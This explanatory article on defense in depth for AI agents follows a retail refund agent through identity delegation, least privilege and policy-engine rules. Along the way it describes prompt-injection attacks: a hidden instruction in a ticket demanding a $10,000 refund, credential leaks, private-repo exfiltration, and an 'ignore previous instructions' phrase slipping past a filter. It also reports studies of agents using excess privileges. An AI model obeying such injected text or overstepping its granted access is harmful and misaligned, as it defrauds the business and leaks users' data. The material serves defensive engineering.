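# Layered security design for AI systems with unpredictable outputs

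## Why unpredictable outputs call for layers of security

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by calling tools, with limited human intervention. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, send email, query a database, or pay out money. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, which produces text one small piece at a time. A chatbot's mistake gives someone a wrong answer, but an agent's mistake can also send money out of an account before anyone notices.

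Agents are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different outputs, and nobody can list everything an agent might do. Security engineers therefore avoid relying on the model's good behavior to keep the system safe. They put several controls around the model so that the failure of one control doesn't by itself cause harm. This approach, called defense in depth, comes from older kinds of safety engineering.

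Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. It advises that, until security practices and standards mature, organizations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritize resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk over efficiency.

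### From a request to a refund

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent with tools to read support tickets, look up orders, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes in that a $149 order arrived damaged, and a support employee asks the agent to handle the new tickets.

The application first builds a prompt, the text that the model works from. According to *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), the prompt combines the developers' system instructions, which set out the agent's purpose and limits, with the user's request and any data the agent has stored or fetched. The model then produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters, here "read the next ticket". Software around the model, called the orchestration layer, runs the tool and adds the ticket's text to the prompt.

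The model then runs again on the longer prompt. It produces a second call to look up the order, which returns a record with a total of $149. A third call requests a refund of $149, and the payment system makes the transfer. This transfer is the first change outside the retailer's own software. A fourth call emails the customer.

The model writes requests and other software carries them out, so a layered design places most of its controls between each request and its effect.

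Now suppose the ticket also contains an instruction to refund $10,000, in white type on a white background. The orchestration layer pastes it into the same prompt as the retailer's instructions. If the model follows it, the third call contains 10,000 instead of 149, even though every other component works correctly. The agent has permission to issue refunds, and the payment system receives a well-formed request.

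Google published a working demonstration of nearly this case in August 2026. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) built a support and refund agent and attacked it with a demand for $10,000 on a $149 order. Their attacker types the demand directly instead of hiding it in a ticket, and also asks the agent to run a script that prints the server's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. They warn that this single message can trigger the payout and leak the keys if the agent runs code without isolation and uses a generic database connection.

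### Randomness is only one source of unpredictability

The best-known source of unpredictability is sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input should always produce the same output.

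Even with random sampling turned off, a language model can give different outputs to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to traffic. Servers process users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which chips add numbers, and because the numbers are rounded, a different order can give a slightly different output. The lab's researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different outputs, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a commentary on the work.

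Engineers can remove this variation if they accept slower service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports fully repeatable output at an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. Users can still sample, because a fixed seed for each request gives the same random draws every time.

Repeatability helps a great deal with debugging but much less with security, because it only guarantees the same output for the same request. Customers write different tickets, in any language and at any length, with attachments, and no test set covers them all. A repeatable agent's output on a new ticket is therefore still unknown. Repeatability could even help an attacker, since a malicious ticket that works once would work every time under the same conditions.

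An agent is also harder to predict because its plan changes with what it reads. Nobody scripts the order of the tool calls. After each result the model runs again and may revise its plan, and Díaz and colleagues point out that every cycle is another opening for faulty logic, drift from what the user wanted, or malicious data. If the order lookup shows that the item is out of stock, the agent might issue a refund, offer a replacement or write to the warehouse. The staff member could make the same request on Monday and Tuesday and get different actions because the tickets in the queue have changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute different actions from identical prompts to random model behavior, variations in the context window (the text available to the model), and changing inputs from the environment.

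### What ordinary security methods take for granted

Security teams have long relied on validating inputs, reviewing code and approving a system before launch. Each method works because somebody knows, at least roughly, how the system handles its inputs.

Input validation has been very successful against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers learned to send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database can never run the data as a command. Prompt injection looks similar. The attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model then follows them. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, while in indirect injection, an attacker with no access to the system plants them where the agent will come across them, as in the refund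 ticket.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks misleads people. An LLM has no separate channel for data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, so a retailer's instructions and a customer's complaint, for example, arrive as one stream. Training can teach a model to prioritize the developers' instructions, and markers around outside text make an attack harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as fully as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

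David C is especially wary of filters that search for known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Saboo and Dong's demonstration shows the problem. Their published filter blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but the attack message in the same post opens with "Ignore all previous instructions", and the extra word gets it past every phrase on the list. The filter is only sample code. A second check, on the database update itself, would still stop a plain $10,000 refund, which is a fair argument for having more than one layer.

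In a code review, a reviewer can read the function that issues refunds and follow each of its branches, but the choice to call that function comes from the model's learned parameters, which have no branches to follow. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, calls the usual code-scanning tools largely ineffective for this part of an agent because the reasoning runs on natural language rather than program logic.

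Approval before launch is not enough on its own because an AI system can change afterward. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (2026) notes that a model update, an edited prompt or a new tool can each introduce new ways to fail. It still calls for regression tests, which check that old behavior survives a change, but describes them as insufficient for a probabilistic component. A single passing test also proves little because, as AWS's *Agentic security* (2026) warns, the same prompt can produce a compliant answer on one request and a violation on the next. If the refund agent goes wrong once in 1,000 tickets, a test of 100 tickets would miss the fault about nine times in ten, while a shop with 5,000 tickets a week would see it about five times a week.

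Permissions go out of date in the same way. The Five Eyes agencies describe a support agent with broad access granted at start-up and a third-party scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions and calls account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. From there, the attacker reaches the neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

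### Hijacked agents and mistaken agents

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update". The agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential information. The Five Eyes agencies imagine an agent that is meant to maximize a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require a restart.

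The refund agent could go wrong in this way too. If a customer mentions two orders in one ticket, the agent might refund the undamaged one. There is no hidden instruction for a filter to find, and the amount may look normal. Capping each refund at the order total stops the $10,000 payout, whether an attacker or a misplaced decimal point caused it, but lets the wrong-order refund through. A design aimed only at prompt injection therefore leaves much of the risk unaddressed.

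David C compares the hijacked agent to a confused deputy, an older term for a component with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable" one and concludes that prompt injection could do whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the retailer, that means planning as though every customer who writes a ticket could use the refund tool directly.

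### Fixed rules and model judgment

Díaz and colleagues divide the defenses into two groups. Deterministic controls are programs outside the model that apply fixed rules and give the same result for the same facts. Their main example is the policy engine, which intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or asks a person to confirm. A rule might block any purchase above $500 and ask for confirmation between $100 and $500. Engineers can test and audit such a rule, and the wording of a ticket can't change how it is applied.

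Fixed rules don't account for context. When an agent sends an email after reading a document, it may be doing what the user asked or leaking data, and a simple rule can't distinguish the two. Model-based controls, which Díaz and colleagues call reasoning-based defenses, can use context. Developers can train the agent's own model on examples of attacks, train a smaller model to detect signs of manipulation in inputs and outputs, or use a model to estimate whether the agent's plan is likely to end badly. These controls can catch attacks that no rule writer foresaw. But they are also non-deterministic, and new attacks may get past them, so Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

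AWS puts deterministic controls first and describes them as a box around the agent that every interaction with the outside world must pass through. Its engineers insist that instructions in a prompt don't count as a boundary, and Saboo and Dong say the same of a line such as "Never refund more than the order total". AWS allows for specialized agents to take over from some of the fixed constraints later, once there is evidence that they do better.

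A deterministic rule gives the same result for the same input, but that result can be wrong. The database check in Saboo and Dong's sample code looks for the text "149.00" anywhere in an update to the orders table. An update that set the refund to $9,000 and mentioned 149.00 elsewhere in the command would always pass. A sound rule would read the refund amount as a number and compare it with the total on record.

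### Guarding a component that nobody can assure

Engineers who work on safety-critical systems make a more general case for putting simple controls around a complicated component. Confidence in such a system requires assurance, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) define in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* as a well-founded claim that harmful failures stay below some rate, such as one in a million demands. Computer-controlled machinery in critical uses often has to fail less than once in a billion. Testing alone can't establish rates that low, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong and why it won't.

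Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can currently understand a machine-learning component well enough to show that it never fails, because its behavior comes from training on examples and its inner workings are opaque. They instead surround the component with simpler guards that check its behavior while it runs. A guard may also use AI, in which case a simpler guard checks it, and the chain ends in conventional software that engineers can assure. The whole system can then support a strong claim with only weak assumptions about the model. For example, the claim that no refund exceeds the order total can rest on a few lines of code and a trustworthy order record, provided that every refund passes through the check.

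The argument depends on a clear definition of failure, because without one the guard has nothing to check against. A refund cap is easy to define, but it is harder to say whether an email to an angry customer promises too much. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) concede that correctness is hard to specify and check for agents doing general office work. They still urge developers to stop trying to align the models and instead engineer systems that use AI safely. Google takes a less strict position and counts training the model to resist attacks as a useful layer. This disagreement hardly matters for the refund cap, but a model's judgment is probably the only automatic check available for the email, so the quality of that model matters a good deal.

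### The layers

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares defense in depth to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together substantially reduce the risk of infection although none is fully effective. Engineers also compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. The comparison with infection makes layered security look somewhat stronger than it is, because an attacker, unlike a virus, searches for the holes. The layers around an agent work best when they fail for different reasons.

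| Layer | What it does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and credentials | Gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs | The agent can refund orders but can't change bank details |
| Fixed rules | Allow, block or escalate each tool call | A rule blocks $10,000 on a $149 order |
| Intent evaluation | Judges whether an action serves what the user asked for and authorized | A check questions a $149 refund on the wrong order |
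| Anomaly detection | Flags behavior that departs from a baseline | An alert follows forty refunds to one card in an hour |
| Containment | Limits what the agent can affect, or stops it | The system suspends the refund tool |

The Five Eyes agencies recommend measures under every one of these headings, but still tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice rules out an agent that pays refunds on its own. AWS would introduce such an agent in stages, with a person approving each payment it recommends until the record of recommendations and outcomes justifies giving it more freedom. The AWS engineers also warn that people who must confirm every action soon start to confirm by reflex.

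## Giving each agent its own identity and limited credentials

The refund agent is safer with its own identity and permissions than with a support employee's login, which would let it do whatever she can do. A person, agent or program that has its own identity and can receive its own permissions is called a principal. Making agents principals is the most important recommendation in the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). The foundation is a standards body for online login, and its members drew on deployments they had seen in finance, healthcare and government contracting. They also report that companies often give identity teams days, not months, to connect an agent. That probably explains much of the login sharing, since it is the quickest way to set up an agent and nobody has to wait for the identity team.

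### Borrowed logins and old keys

In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened *Back to the Future* with a warning that people setting up agents were sharing passwords again, a habit security staff have discouraged for decades. If the refund agent logs in as the employee, a $10,000 refund is recorded under her name, and an investigator can't tell from that record whether she, the agent or a customer steering the agent was responsible. Members of the OpenID Foundation describe private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to email as partners during merger talks, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Shared logins also make monitoring less effective, because rate limits and anomaly alarms are designed for accounts used by one actor with fairly steady habits.

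When several programs share a service account, the same problem arises with software as with people. The retailer couldn't tell the refund agent from the warehouse agent in its logs, and couldn't switch one off without the other.

With a separate identity, the retailer can also hold the agent to stricter rules than the person it works for. AWS offers a version of this for agents that reach its cloud through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. AWS's own servers attach a marker that callers can't forge to every call they pass on. A company can then write a rule that lets an employee delete a file but blocks the same deletion when it comes through an agent. If the company runs its own MCP server, that server sets the marker, so the rule is only as trustworthy as the server's code.

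NIST also criticizes long-lived keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who has a copy can use it. Developers often leave these keys in configuration files and logs. Tokens, which are signed records of what their holder may do, usually expire. But members of the OpenID Foundation have seen production systems store four-month tokens for agents to use, which is nearly as risky as storing permanent keys.

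NIST adds that switching to modern tokens doesn't fix overly broad permissions, because a company can put a broad role into a modern token. Agents make this worse, since they try several routes to a goal and may come across a forgotten credential. NIST is also concerned about agents that run on an employee's own computer under her account. They inherit her files and permissions, and no central register lists them. It suggests confining them to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of the machine.

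### One delegation, step by step

Take the damaged $149 order again and call it order 58213. The support employee may read any order and refund up to $500. A well-designed delegation goes roughly like this:

1. The agent proves its identity. When its program starts, an identity service checks the machine and process it runs on and issues a short-lived cryptographic document. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) defines the format. The program renews the document automatically, so nobody has to store a password for it.
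2. The agent asks a token service for authority. It sends the employee's token, from her own sign-in, together with its identity document, and names the service it wants to call. OAuth, the framework behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, defines this trade as Token Exchange.
3. The token service checks what the employee may do and what this agent may do for her. It then issues a separate token for each recipient, here one for the order database and one for the payment service.
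4. The agent calls the payment service with the payment token and signs the request with a private key. The service checks the signature, the recipient, the expiry and the amount before it pays.
5. The agent passes some work on. It wants a sub-agent to check the delivery details, so it trades its order-database token for one that lets the sub-agent read order 58213 for two minutes.

The payment token might have these fields. The names in brackets are the standard ones.

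| Field | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| User (`sub`) | The support employee | Records whose authority the agent is using |
| Agent (`act`) | The refund agent | Separates its actions from hers in the log |
| Recipient (`aud`) | The payment service | Makes the token useless at any other service |
| Permitted action (`authorization_details`) | Refund order 58213 | Rules out other orders and other actions |
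| Amount (same field) | At most $149 | Rules out the $10,000 refund |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Five minutes after issue | Limits how long a mistake can last |
| Key (`cnf`) | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Makes a stolen copy useless without the private key |

The first two rows separate delegation from impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, explains the difference. An agent that impersonates the employee presents a token that identifies only her. A delegated token identifies both her and the agent, so the payment service can log who authorized the refund and which agent made it.

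If the token service accepts any amount the model submits, a prompt injection in the ticket can still result in a token for $500, the employee's own limit. The $149 has to come from the order record, through software that the ticket's text can't influence.

Five minutes is also long enough to use the token twice. South suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time, and a limit of one seems right for refunds. The OpenID Foundation wants most agent tokens to expire within minutes, while AWS's sample code requests credentials for an hour.

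### Attenuation

Step 5 is an example of attenuation, which means narrowing permissions each time someone passes them on. If P stands for the set of permissions a principal holds and N for the set a task needs, the rule is:

P(delegate) ⊆ P(delegator) ∩ N(task)

The delegate gets nothing that the delegator lacks and nothing that the task doesn't call for. The sign is "subset" and not "equals" because a policy may grant less still. Suppose that checking a delivery takes the order record and the courier's tracking record. The refund agent can read the order but has no access to the courier's system. The intersection contains only the order, so the sub-agent can't finish the job until a person widens the refund agent's permissions. That is annoying, but it is the rule working as intended. Applied at every handoff, the rule means that permissions can only shrink along the chain:

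P(last delegate) ⊆ P(first delegator) ∩ N(task 1) ∩ … ∩ N(task n)

In AWS, a role sets the most an agent may do, and the agent requests temporary credentials with an extra policy for each tool. AWS allows only what both the role and the policy allow, so a read-only policy limits the credentials to reading even when the role is broad.

In Token Exchange a central service does the narrowing, which keeps policy in one place but adds a network call to each handoff. South also describes Macaroons and Biscuits, two token formats that let a holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. They suit fast-moving networks of agents, but if the user withdraws the original permission, nothing reliably carries the news to the copies further down the chain. (A later section takes up how to cancel tokens after an alarm.)

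The rule limits each delegation chain separately, so an agent that receives email access from one delegator and payment access from another ends up with both. It also assumes a single delegator. The OpenID Foundation describes an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions, and says current frameworks cannot express whose permissions apply. The safe choice is to grant only the permissions all twelve share, though this may leave the agent able to do very little.

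### What the standards add, and how finished they are

Most of the pieces in the walkthrough exist. Token Exchange dates from 2020. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the method behind the signature in step 4, became a standard in 2023. So did Rich Authorization Requests, which let a program ask for "refund order 58213, up to $149" instead of a general permission to issue refunds. SPIFFE runs in production. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, was still working on the method for signing in to OAuth services with a SPIFFE identity, according to the agenda for its OAuth group's July meeting (IETF, 2026).

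South points out that SPIFFE depends on control over the infrastructure, because the identity service has to inspect the machine the agent runs on. A shipping company can't inspect the retailer's servers, so the agent's SPIFFE identity doesn't mean much to the shipping company.

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF working group on how programs identify themselves to one another across systems. In July 2026, its chairs listed seven documents, one in last call and one under review by an area director, and asked people with new ideas to help finish the existing work first (IETF, *Welcome and Chair Updates*, 2026). Even so, by September the group had adopted a draft specifically about agents, which began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). In a presentation to the IETF, they treat agents as another kind of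 running program, with WIMSE for identity and authentication and OAuth for authorization and delegation.

Inside the retailer's systems, the payment service may call a ledger, which may call a fraud checker, and each must verify that a real request lies behind the refund. The draft *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) has the service at the edge exchange the incoming token for a signed one that contains the user, the request and its details. Every internal service receives the same token. If an attacker takes over the ledger, the signature exposes any attempt to change the refund from $149 to $10,000. But the signature won't expose an amount that was already wrong at the edge.

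These tokens should last minutes or less, but the draft lets the issuing service set a later expiry than that of the token it received in exchange. It is therefore worth checking whether a service limits the new token's lifetime as well as its permissions.

| Standard | What it adds | Status in the latest documents |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Trades the user's token for a narrower one that lists user and agent | Published standard |
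| SPIFFE | Identifies a running program without a stored secret | In production; OAuth sign-in still a draft |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a private key | Published standard; extension for MCP in draft in March 2026 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a permission in detail, including amounts | Published standard |
| WIMSE | Carries a program's identity between systems | Drafts, the furthest of them under review in July 2026 |
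| Transaction Tokens | Keeps user and request details intact across internal services | Draft 11, with working-group consensus; submission to IETF leadership planned for December 2026 |

An extension of Transaction Tokens for agents, Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, was still one person's proposal in May.

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST laboratory project to show how the pieces fit together and produce a practical guide. The project would cover agents that companies run themselves and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for November on NIST's next steps.

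### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

The attacker Saboo and Dong describe also targeted the server's passwords and keys. This works only if the agent can access them. A credential broker, a separate program between the agent and the services it uses, prevents that access.

The agent sends the broker a request that contains no secret, such as a $149 refund for order 58213. The broker verifies the agent's identity, checks that it may make this call, attaches the payment system's key, forwards the request and returns the result without the key. The key never enters the model's context, so no injected instruction can get the model to repeat it.

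South recommends this kind of gateway for older services too. It accepts a modern token containing both identities and swaps it for the plain API key the service expects. The OpenID Foundation noted in March 2026 that direct access to most companies' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required API keys. It added that some organizations ran gateways solely to keep those keys away from their agents.

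Secrets can also reach an agent through the conversation. MCP lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that a tool could use this to ask for a password. South describes an extension that sends the user to a trusted web page instead, so the password never passes through the agent's software.

A broker prevents credential theft but not misuse, since a hijacked agent can ask the broker to make the call. It also covers only the calls that go through it. AWS cautions that coding agents can often run shell commands and contact cloud services directly, bypassing the MCP server and any checks on it. If credentials are stored on the same machine, the agent can take them from there.

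### The confused deputy

Someone can also trick the agent into misusing its authority, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Separate identities and delegated tokens work well against one form of this problem but do little against another.

A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how an agent with broad permissions can do things for a user that the user isn't allowed to do. A company lets an update agent write anywhere on its machines' file systems. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The deletion would fail if the agent had to use a token that allowed only actions permitted to both the agent and the employee, since the employee has no right to delete those logs.

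In the example of the refund ticket with the hidden instruction, the agent works for a support employee who is allowed to issue refunds, and its token correctly lists her, the agent and the payment service. The token doesn't list the customer whose instruction changed the agent's plan, because the customer never requested anything from the token service. Intersecting the permissions of the listed parties therefore doesn't take the customer's permissions into account.

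The same gap is behind a known attack on agents connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses this attack as its main example. An instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents. The user was allowed to read them, so even a perfect record of which user and agent were acting would not have helped. A token restricted to reading the one public repository would have stopped the attack.

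Narrow tokens don't prevent smaller errors, such as a refund on the wrong order. The retailer's software may fetch a token for that order in which every field is valid, and the payment service then pays the refund. DPoP doesn't help, because the agent holds the private key and signs the mistaken request itself. Catching this error requires a check on the action. The next two sections cover applying fixed rules to individual calls and comparing actions with what the user asked for.

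A trusted identity can even help hide an attack. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The log entries look legitimate because they carry the agent's name, which delays detection.

### Nobody knows the minimum in advance

Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. For an ordinary program, a developer can read the code and list what it calls. This is harder for agents, and Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions an agent will need to take.

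The GitHub example shows why it's hard to match an agent's access to its task. With one common kind of token, a coding assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. But the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. Granting enough access for all three tasks gives the assistant far more than it needs for the first, while granting only what the first needs means asking the user for permission at each later step. People tire of those requests, as a later section discusses.

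AWS advises companies to assume that an agent could use every permission it holds, and to decide how much damage they could accept if it did. This approach doesn't require predicting what the agent will do, but it also doesn't help companies determine which permissions the agent will need.

Excess permission is an old problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged. Agents also raise the question of whether the model uses excess permissions when it doesn't have to.

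Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested in simulation whether models use high-privilege tools when low-privilege ones would do. They wrote 544 scenarios across eight domains such as databases and healthcare. Each gave the model a task and six tools, three low-privilege and three high-privilege. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and then human reviewers, checked that any of the six could do the task. GPT-5.2 was also one of the eleven models tested. The low-privilege tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to privilege, such as a connection error. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if, within five turns, the model used a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one.

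Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Tool failures made the behavior much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Prompt-based controls helped only a little once tools started failing, whereas further training reduced the behavior substantially.

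The scoring is strict, since a person whose calendar tool had failed twice might well use the administrator's version. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested. Still, agents seem to use their extra permissions during ordinary outages, which aren't rare.

Two other measurements from May 2026 concern skills, the packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for particular jobs. *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed over-privileged behavior in 7,033 of 16,743 test tasks, or 42%. Slightly more of these cases involved unneeded actions than unneeded data. *SkillScope* constructed the tasks from the skills, so the 42% doesn't measure how often everyday requests go wrong. *FORTIS* (2026) found over-privilege across model families under ordinary conditions, with no attacker, and describes it as a structural tendency of current frontier models. Yang and colleagues' results, which range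 from under 10% to nearly 65%, suggest that the choice of model matters more than that description implies.

Parkinson and colleagues propose permissions that stretch and then spring back. The agent starts with a small baseline. It can borrow more, up to a limit that its owner sets, and each loan expires: after 60 minutes for reading, say, and 20 for writing. Loans draw on a budget that refills over time, at this rate:

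cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering), and h rises when the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s grows as a session approaches a forbidden combination, which in their example is untrusted input, private data and a channel to the outside in the same session. s is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The credential issuer refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

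An agent that has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute to read a public repository's code. Writing to the repository opens an outside channel, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The model receives these rates and can choose the route that uses fewer units or give up a permission early.

In the simulated attack, an injected instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another. The agent gets access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and the owner receives a single request for 22 more. When the budget runs out, the issuer revokes access to all eight, well before that access was due to expire. It refuses both of the agent's attempts to publish, one before the budget runs out and one after, because it has a record that the session accessed private data.

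The parameters are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether models respond to the prices. The refusals work either way, but only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer. A tool that keeps its own stored key bypasses it. The rule against combinations blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner makes an exception. A budget limits how long an agent holds private data, but reading a file into its context takes only a few seconds.

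## Checking every tool call against fixed rules

A call can carry a token that is correct in every field and still be one the retailer doesn't want, such as a second refund on an order it has already refunded. The next layer, the policy engine, checks the call itself against fixed rules before the tool runs.

### What the engine looks at

Most designs use an enforcement point and a decision point. The enforcement point sits between the agent and its tools and holds each call until the decision point has applied the rules and returned a verdict. In a small system both can be functions in the same program, but a company with thirty agents will probably want one decision point for all of them, so that it can change the refund limit in one place.

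The model supplies only the tool's name and parameters, but the engine requires more information. Díaz and colleagues mention the action's risk (whether it moves money and whether anyone can undo it), the current context, and possibly the agent's earlier actions. For a refund, the engine would take the agent's and employee's identities from the token, and the order total and any earlier refunds from the order database.

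The engine can allow a call, block it or ask a person. Google's purchase rule allows purchases under $100, asks the user about those between $100 and $500, and blocks those above $500. The upper limit holds even when the user clicks "yes" without reading, and the rule interrupts the user only for purchases where a mistake would matter. Another of Google's example rules depends on earlier events. An agent that has just processed data from a known suspicious source can't send email outside the company unless the user explicitly approves.

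Under default-deny, the engine blocks any call that matches no rule. This works because the retailer can list the few things it wants the refund agent to do. Suppose a developer gives the agent a store-credit tool and forgets to write a rule for it. With default-deny, the tool fails the first time the agent tries it, and somebody complains. With default-allow, the agent can hand out unlimited credit, and no complaint reveals the missing rule. The engine should also block a call when it can't complete a check. For example, if the order database doesn't respond, the engine has no total to compare the refund with.

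### Closing the other routes

Like the credential broker, the engine covers only the calls that pass through it. A refund agent that can run commands on a server holding the payment key could pay a customer without calling the refund tool, and it might try this on its own after the engine blocks a refund.

AWS routes all tool calls through a gateway that checks individual parameters, so a rule can depend on the amount of a refund and not just on whether the agent may issue refunds. Which calls get checked also depends on how a company installs the check. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers its policy engine as either a proxy or a library. The proxy needs no changes to the agent but misses any tools built into the agent product. The library covers built-in tools too, but requires adding a few lines of code to the agent.

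It is more secure for the payment service to refuse every request that doesn't come through the enforcement point. The retailer then doesn't have to predict every way around that point, because the agent has no credential that works on any other route. The credential broker from the previous section is a good place to run the engine, since it already holds the keys.

### A refund rule, and the total it forgets

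A first rule for the refund agent might look like this:

```
when the agent calls refund(order_id, amount):
    order = order_database.find(order_id)
    if order is missing:        BLOCK
    if amount <= 0:             BLOCK
    if amount > order.total:    BLOCK
    if amount > 500:            BLOCK
    if amount > 200:            ASK
    otherwise:                  ALLOW
when the agent calls a tool that has no rule:
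                                BLOCK
```

The engine blocks the $10,000 refund and allows the $149 one. The retailer sets the lower threshold at $200 instead of Google's $100 so that ordinary refunds don't need a person's approval.

Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent issue the correct refund 100 times. Each call is for $149 on a $149 order and is under $200, so the engine allows them all, for a total of $14,900. The agent could also repeat a refund by accident, for example if it mistakes a slow reply from the payment service for a failure and retries. Google's purchase thresholds have the same gap, since an agent could make fifty $99 purchases, totaling $4,950, without asking the user.

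The rule needs two more lines, which go before the check for $200:

```
    if order.refunded + amount > order.total:     BLOCK
    if agent.refunded_today + amount > 2000:      ASK
```

The first line blocks a second refund on the same order. The second line limits an attacker who spreads refunds over many orders. Thirteen refunds of $149 come to $1,937, and a fourteenth would push the day's total past $2,000, so the engine refers it to a person. The check for negative amounts matters more now, because a "refund" of minus $1,000 would otherwise lower the day's total and allow more refunds.

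Running totals are harder to implement correctly than they look in the pseudocode. If ten calls arrive at the same moment, all ten may pass because each reads a total of $0 before any other call raises it. The engine therefore has to check the total and reserve the amount in one step, then release the reservation if the payment fails. The total also has to persist across sessions, or an attacker can reset it by opening a new ticket.

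The limit is a compromise between allowing legitimate refunds and limiting theft. A shop with 5,000 tickets a week might refund more than $2,000 by noon and would need a much higher cap. An attacker could then steal whatever part of the cap legitimate refunds leave unused each day. Anomaly detection is meant to catch that kind of theft.

### Rules that depend on what the agent has read

Besides a running total, an engine can keep a record of where the agent's information came from, which engineers call taint tracking. In the simplest form, the enforcement point keeps a flag for each session. The flag is off at first, turns on when a tool first returns content that an outsider could have written, and stays on until the session ends. Rules can be stricter while the flag is on. The software sets the flag based on which tool ran, so the wording of the content does not affect it.

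The refund agent's first call sets the flag because it reads a ticket. Google's email rule avoids this problem by reacting only to sources already known to be suspicious, but that means it misses a malicious ticket from a new customer. An agent whose job is to read messages from strangers needs a more fine-grained check than a single flag.

A finer version marks each piece of data. According to Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, this requires software to mark sensitive data when the agent reads it, keep the marks across sessions, and block any call that would send marked data to an unauthorized destination. In their example, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, but an instruction planted in a log file gets the agent to add the program's passwords to the report. The user asked for the email and the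 teammate is the right recipient, so only the origin of the data reveals the problem.

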